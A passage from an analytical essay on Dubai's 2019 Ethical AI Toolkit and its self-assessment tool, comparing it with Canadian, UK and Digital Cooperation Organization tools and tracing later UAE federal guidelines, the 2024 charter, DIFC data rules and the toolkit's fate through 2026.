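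The best argument for the tool is that filling it in makes people think about problems they would otherwise miss. *Ethics-Based Auditing* describes this kind of deliberation among developers and managers as one of the main benefits of auditing, and the RTA's staff reported it. Their testimony is plausible but weak evidence, since it comes second-hand from the office that made the tool. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ran four workshops in which 17 early-career researchers tried two other toolkits. Examples and open-ended questions helped the participants understand the values involved and think about how to build them into AI systems. Dubai's form has both, in its suggested mitigations and the questions attached to them. These may well do more good than the score, though they do not count towards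 it.

### Comparison with other assessment tools

Canada introduced a much stricter system three months after Dubai's launch. Federal departments have had to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the version in use in May 2026, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A high score in Canada means that a system is risky, whereas in Dubai it means that an organisation thinks it has followed the advice.

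Good mitigation can lower a Canadian score only a little. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score, and one that earns less gets no reduction. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56% of the maximum, which is Level III, or high impact. With 62 mitigation points, the department could bring the score down to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II, but no amount of mitigation could bring it down to Level I. In Dubai's tool, by contrast, the stakes determine which guidelines apply, and an organisation can then score 100% however dangerous the system is.

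The Canadian level determines what kind of peer review the department needs and how much people must be involved in decisions. Departments must do the assessment at the start of the design phase, repeat it before the system goes into service and publish the final results. Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a workload of claims gives its risk score of 30, mitigation score of 29 and Level 1 rating, along with the department's answers, but readers cannot look up this information for the RTA's 15 projects.

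Canada's departments still answer the questions themselves, though they should be ready to show supporting documents. Oddly, under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, not knowing the answer therefore makes a system look safer.

The UK government published a self-assessment tool in December 2025 for public sector teams working on AI or other data-driven technology. The UK government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) reports that more than 100 users across government had given feedback on the guidance that includes the tool, with an update due in the first half of 2026. An earlier version of the guidance, the *Data Ethics Framework* (2020), included a scoring scale. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) presents the new tool mainly as a way to record decisions and share lessons with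 colleagues over the life of a project. Teams "should" use it, much as in Dubai, but central government departments must also publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. The public can therefore learn something about a system even if the team keeps its self-assessment private. The guidance also covers privacy, safety and the environment, which Dubai's questionnaire does not.

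*Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025) describes another voluntary tool, from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that had 16 member states in February 2025. The tool has separate questionnaires for developers and for organisations that use AI. Users rate the severity and likelihood of harm from 1 to 5, and the tool multiplies the average severity by the average likelihood. A score of up to 2 is low risk, above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and above 9 is high.

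The tool does this separately for six kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy and environmental harm. It also gives an overall rating, but bases its recommendations mainly on the separate ones, because the organisation holds that excellence in one area cannot make up for failings in another. This addresses the problem in the worked example, where good marks for transparency could hide a complete lack of bias testing. Smart Dubai could have gained much the same benefit by reporting four scores instead of one. But the newer tool depends just as much on honest answers. If an employer rated the likelihood of discrimination at 1, the result could not exceed 5, so its hiring software would not count as high risk however severe the harm.

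## Federal guidelines, newer Dubai policies and the fate of the toolkit, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Digital Dubai announced that it would build on the toolkit by surveying public bodies and companies about AI, training officials in AI ethics, and running three trials of AI assurance. Assurance, a term from accounting, covers audits, certificates and other ways of giving outsiders trustworthy information about a system. The trials could have started to fix the main weakness of the self-assessment tool, which is that nobody checks the answers. Digital Dubai also thought the European Commission's proposal for heavier regulation might lead to more AI audits.

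### What became of the 2021 plans

The survey that Digital Dubai had planned with the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) and an AI university almost certainly went ahead. Its likely result is *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Impact in Dubai* (2023), which MBRSG produced with Digital Dubai and with support from Microsoft. The report draws on three surveys of government bodies and companies, with data from 2021 to 2023.

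Four years after the toolkit's launch, AI ethics management systems were "still not universally adopted" in the Dubai government, according to Zawya's *MBRSG launches major report on advancing AI impact on the digital economy*. The announcement gave no percentage, so anywhere from a few agencies to nearly all of them might have had such a system. Agencies' concerns about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, were mainly ethical.

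The idea for the training course came out of a 2021 meeting of the AI Ethics Advisory Board. Digital Dubai wanted to teach government decision-makers and data specialists to consider ethical risks when designing and introducing AI systems. It is unclear whether the course ever ran. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2025) reports that judicial professionals in Dubai must take a course called "Ethical AI and Algorithm Governance", but nothing links it to Digital Dubai's plan.

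The 2021 meeting is also the board's last known meeting. Digital Dubai does not seem to have announced that it closed the board, and the members may have kept meeting without publicity.

Digital Dubai does not appear to have published any results from the three assurance trials, which may never have taken place. According to LRQA's marketing, the office later worked with LRQA, a certification company, on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The standard deals with how an organisation manages AI as a whole, so a certifier could approve an employer's procedures for assigning responsibility and reviewing risks without finding out whether its hiring software treats men and women fairly. The assurance trials might instead have tested individual systems.

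Companies can apply for a separate certificate, the Dubai AI Seal. The first to reach its highest tier included IBM and the telecoms group e&, formerly Etisalat, both of which had commented on Smart Dubai's draft guidelines. Companies will need the seal to take part in future government-led AI projects, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Seal sets industry standard for trusted AI*. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to apply, which they never had for using the self-assessment tool.

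### The federal guidelines of December 2022

The UAE's federal government did more than Digital Dubai to develop the 2019 text further. It kept the four Dubai headings of fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, and added four principles: AI should be robust, safe and secure; centred on people; environmentally sustainable; and respectful of privacy.

Three of the additions gave practical content to Dubai principles that Smart Dubai had left as single statements. Some of the new headings even repeat the Dubai wording almost exactly. The coverage is uneven, though:

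| Dubai principle without guidelines of its own | Closest federal advice |
|---|---|
| Safe, secure and under human control | Designated people should be able to override a system or reverse its decisions. Operators should test it in unexpected situations and have a fallback plan. |
| Unable to hurt, destroy or deceive people on their own | Systems should inform people and not manipulate them. Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. |
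| Human values and benefit to society | Developers should design systems to follow the values of the community they serve. Systems should nudge people only with their explicit consent. |
| A plan for more and more intelligent AI | No plan, but humanity should keep the final decision, with AI assisting. |
| Global governance | Little beyond cooperation on weapons and safety standards. |
| Benefits for all of society | Everyone should have access to the benefits of AI. |
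| Human values, freedom and dignity | Organisations should consider human rights assessments where needed, and outsiders should have a way to report possible violations. |
| Respect for privacy | Organisations should consider training models with little or no sensitive data, control who can see personal data, and review whether users can withdraw consent. |

The fourth addition, on the environment, has no counterpart among the Dubai principles. Under it, developers should estimate the energy use and carbon emissions of their systems and consider smaller models.

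A hospital with a diagnostic system would get more help from the federal guidelines than from Dubai's. It would learn that designated staff should be able to overrule the system and that the hospital should decide who may see patients' data. It would still have to decide on its own how long to keep their records.

The advice on community values is harder to apply. If a company has always hired mainly from one nationality, its managers could describe that as a workplace norm, and software that followed it would break the fairness principle. The UAE Government recognises that principles can conflict and advises organisations to document their trade-offs, but it leaves the choice to them.

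The new document is narrower than Dubai's tool in that it applies only to systems that make or inform significant decisions, including critical ones. Like Dubai's tool, it is voluntary in both the public and private sectors. In 2022 the national AI Office was also preparing guidelines for federal AI purchases and a seal of approval for ethical AI companies. Either could have given firms a reason to follow the document's advice even without a law requiring it.

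The AI Office also hosts its own copy of Smart Dubai's self-assessment tool, which was online in November 2025. In this version, users assess a system against the federal guidelines, and the disclaimer names the AI Office instead of Digital Dubai. The weighting is the same, and there are still no audits. The AI Office planned to use the data to monitor adoption, and perhaps eventually to let organisations compare their scores with others'.

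Smart Dubai had hoped for common policies beyond the emirate, and to some extent these emerged. But organisations in Dubai could now follow a broader federal text with the same core, so they had little reason to consult Smart Dubai's original.

### The United Nations-backed case study

The most favourable account of the toolkit is Song's case study, which a United Nations smart-cities initiative published in 2024. Song reports "widespread adoption and positive outcomes across various sectors" and credits the principles with improving transparency, accountability and ethical decision-making.

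Song and all five people interviewed for the study came from the Dubai Digital Authority or its data arm, so it was hardly an outside evaluation. One interviewee, the adviser Okan Geray, also reviewed the study, chaired the United Nations initiative and had sat on the toolkit's advisory board. None of those consulted represented an agency that used the tool or a person affected by an AI system.

Song's only figures on use come from Smart Dubai's February 2020 announcement, *AI Self-Assessment Tool has been used on 18 AI use cases*, and omit DEWA's later results. Even with those results, the evidence would cover only public bodies and stop at 2020, well short of showing widespread adoption across sectors.

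Song also describes the tool as a test of "AI readiness", covering an organisation's data, technology and general preparedness. Smart Dubai says the score measures a system's "general ethics level", but an employer with excellent data and skilled engineers could be ready to introduce hiring software that is unfair. Song gives the tool's purpose correctly elsewhere in the study, so this passage may describe a different questionnaire by mistake.

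A later study of government employees is more informative about what reached the workplace. Channel Post MEA's *94% of Dubai Government Staff Optimistic About Generative AI in the Workplace* (2025) reports that the study covered 1,531 people in 34 departments from October 2023 to October 2024. According to MBRSG, four in ten knew of no guidelines on the ethical use of AI in their work, although 83% thought ethical guidelines for generative AI would have a positive effect.

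The study did not measure use of the 2019 tool. Engineers and purchasing managers need the toolkit more than someone who drafts emails with a chatbot, and they might know it well. Still, many employees in the study were using AI without knowing of any ethical guidance, more than four years after Smart Dubai first published its own.

### The charter and the remark about law

In June 2024 the federal cabinet announced a charter for AI, though the Oxford Institute dates it to July. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* sets out twelve principles, the same number as Dubai's. It covers the familiar subjects of safety, bias, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. It also promotes technological excellence and peaceful coexistence with AI, and emphasises compliance with treaties and existing laws.

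The charter is less useful than the 2019 guidelines for checking a particular AI system. For example, it favours changing or removing systems that pose risks, but sets no test for when a risk is serious enough. The charter is not binding either. It has still become a reference point for later policy. The UAE Government's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* presents its policy as an extension of the charter.

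The day before the cabinet's announcement, Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, named 22 chief AI officers to lead plans and programmes for AI and other advanced technology in the emirate's government bodies. An officer with authority across an agency could insist on ethical assessments more easily than an engineer on one project. But Dubai Media Office's *Dubai is rapidly strengthening its position as a global AI hub* presents the appointments as part of a drive to expand Dubai's AI sector, so an officer might also feel pressure to get systems running quickly.

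The same week, Saeed Al Falasi, director of the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, told Zawya that Dubai would abide by the new federal charter. Zawya's reporter also paraphrased him as saying that nobody will abide by a framework unless it becomes law. The centre was created in 2023 to promote AI in government. According to DCAI (2024), it is a joint venture of the Dubai Future Foundation, Digital Dubai and DEWA.

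This was a striking statement from the head of a centre part-owned by Digital Dubai, which had relied on voluntary guidance for five years. But the wording is the reporter's, and the surrounding conversation was about data governance, so Al Falasi may have meant rules on data rather than AI ethics. In the quotation that follows, he said "This is exactly where we're heading toward" and then talked about the city's skills with data. He gave no timetable for a law.

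Al Falasi's remark goes too far as a general claim, because the RTA and DEWA used the toolkit without a law requiring it. But both had internal rules about it, while companies had no such rules and are not known to have used it. The record therefore supports a more modest claim, that organisations are more likely to follow guidance when somebody with authority over them makes it compulsory.

Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, found a similar reliance on voluntary measures across the Gulf. They studied the national AI strategies and related policies of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states from 2018 to 2024. The governments favoured "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles without binding rules. The researchers accept that this helps governments introduce AI quickly, but doubt that anyone can enforce the ethical standards and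 warn of "ethicswashing". They recommend stronger legal mechanisms and a larger role for people outside government.

Their evidence is documentary, so it cannot show how often organisations follow voluntary advice. They also note that political direction in the Gulf comes from senior leaders. For a government department in Dubai, an instruction from the crown prince may be as effective as a law. A private employer has no comparable reason to follow non-binding principles, and a rejected job applicant cannot enforce them against the department or the employer.

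### Dubai's AI Policy for Government Entities

Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation launched the AI Policy for Government Entities in April 2025. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), the policy followed from commitments made at a 2024 government meeting on AI and sets a single framework for all departments. Its stated principles are explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation.

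Only explainability shares its name with one of the four subjects of the 2019 guidelines. Interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, has more to do with running a government than with ethics. Fairness and accountability might still appear in the policy's details, since the announcement includes a promise of ethical safeguards at every stage of an AI project.

The announcement does not mention the Ethical AI Toolkit or a penalty for departments that ignore the policy. The framework covers all government departments, which makes it sound more like an instruction than the 2019 guidelines did. But the full policy does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether departments must comply or whether the self-assessment tool is part of the process.

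The State of AI Report, launched with the policy, covers more than 100 uses of AI in areas including healthcare, recruitment and compliance, many of them already in operation. Digital Dubai demonstrated hiring platforms at the event, so hiring software, an example in the 2019 guidelines, is now a practical concern for the government. The announcement includes no ethics scores for these systems.

Digital Dubai issued another framework for government bodies in April 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*, it is meant to help them move from separate AI projects to a connected system. A team led by the office's director of infrastructure and operations wrote it. By then Digital Dubai's published work on AI was mainly about introducing the technology across government, with ethics only one part of it.

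### Binding rules in the financial centre

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own civil and commercial laws and its own courts, does have binding rules. In September 2023 it amended its data protection rules to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025).

The new Regulation 10 requires that people know when such a system is processing their data. The system may process data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved, and its design must meet requirements on fairness, transparency, security and accountability. A separate article of the data protection law lets people object to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious consequences, and then require a manual review.

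Suppose an employer in the financial centre and another elsewhere in Dubai use the same software to reject job applicants automatically. An applicant rejected by the first employer can probably demand that a person review the decision, while the second employer can legally ignore the federal advice on appeals. The right inside the centre covers only decisions made solely by software, so it does not apply when a recruiter makes a genuine final decision.

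In 2019 Smart Dubai argued that AI was too immature for fixed rules. The financial centre's rules undermine that argument, because lawmakers in the same city wrote them less than five years later for systems that process personal data. Their practical effect is less certain. The Chambers guide reported no known enforcement action relating to AI in the UAE as of May 2025.

### The toolkit in late 2026

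Digital Dubai does not appear to have revised or formally withdrawn the toolkit. Smart Dubai's page about it was online in April 2024, but it is unclear whether the office still offers the guidelines and a working questionnaire in December 2026. The office's last known plans for developing the toolkit date from 2021.

Legal guides and databases still refer to the toolkit. The 2025 Chambers guide cites it as Digital Dubai's guidance on responsible AI, GCC LexAI listed the guidelines as a framework in May 2026, and OECD's *مبادئ وأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* still had an entry for them in December 2026. These references suggest that people can find the document, but a database may list a policy long after anyone has stopped using it. The Oxford Institute's survey of AI in the UAE's justice system names the charter and the federal guidelines as examples of general guidance, but not the Dubai toolkit.

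There is less evidence from agencies. Dubai Culture, the emirate's culture authority, committed itself to following "the AI Ethics Guidelines" in its AI management policy, *سياسة نظام إدارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024). It did not specify whether it meant Dubai's guidelines or the federal ones, and the Arabic version of the policy omits them. The authority was more specific about ISO/IEC 42001 and an AI security policy from the Dubai Electronic Security Centre.

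Federal bodies have continued to issue guidance on narrower subjects. In August 2026 a national committee published a guide to designing government services with AI agents, which can complete a request on a person's behalf (Emarat Al Youm, *دليل موحد لتصميم الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد*, 2026). The following month the justice minister launched guiding principles for the use of AI in law firms (عابد, *وزير العدل يُطلق المبادئ الاسترشادية لاستخدام أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي في مكاتب المحاماة*, 2026). The 2019 tool would be an awkward fit for a department that wanted to use an agent, because the tool classifies a system by the decisions it makes. An agent may take dozens of small steps to renew a licence or pay a fee, and a mistake in any of them could affect the outcome.
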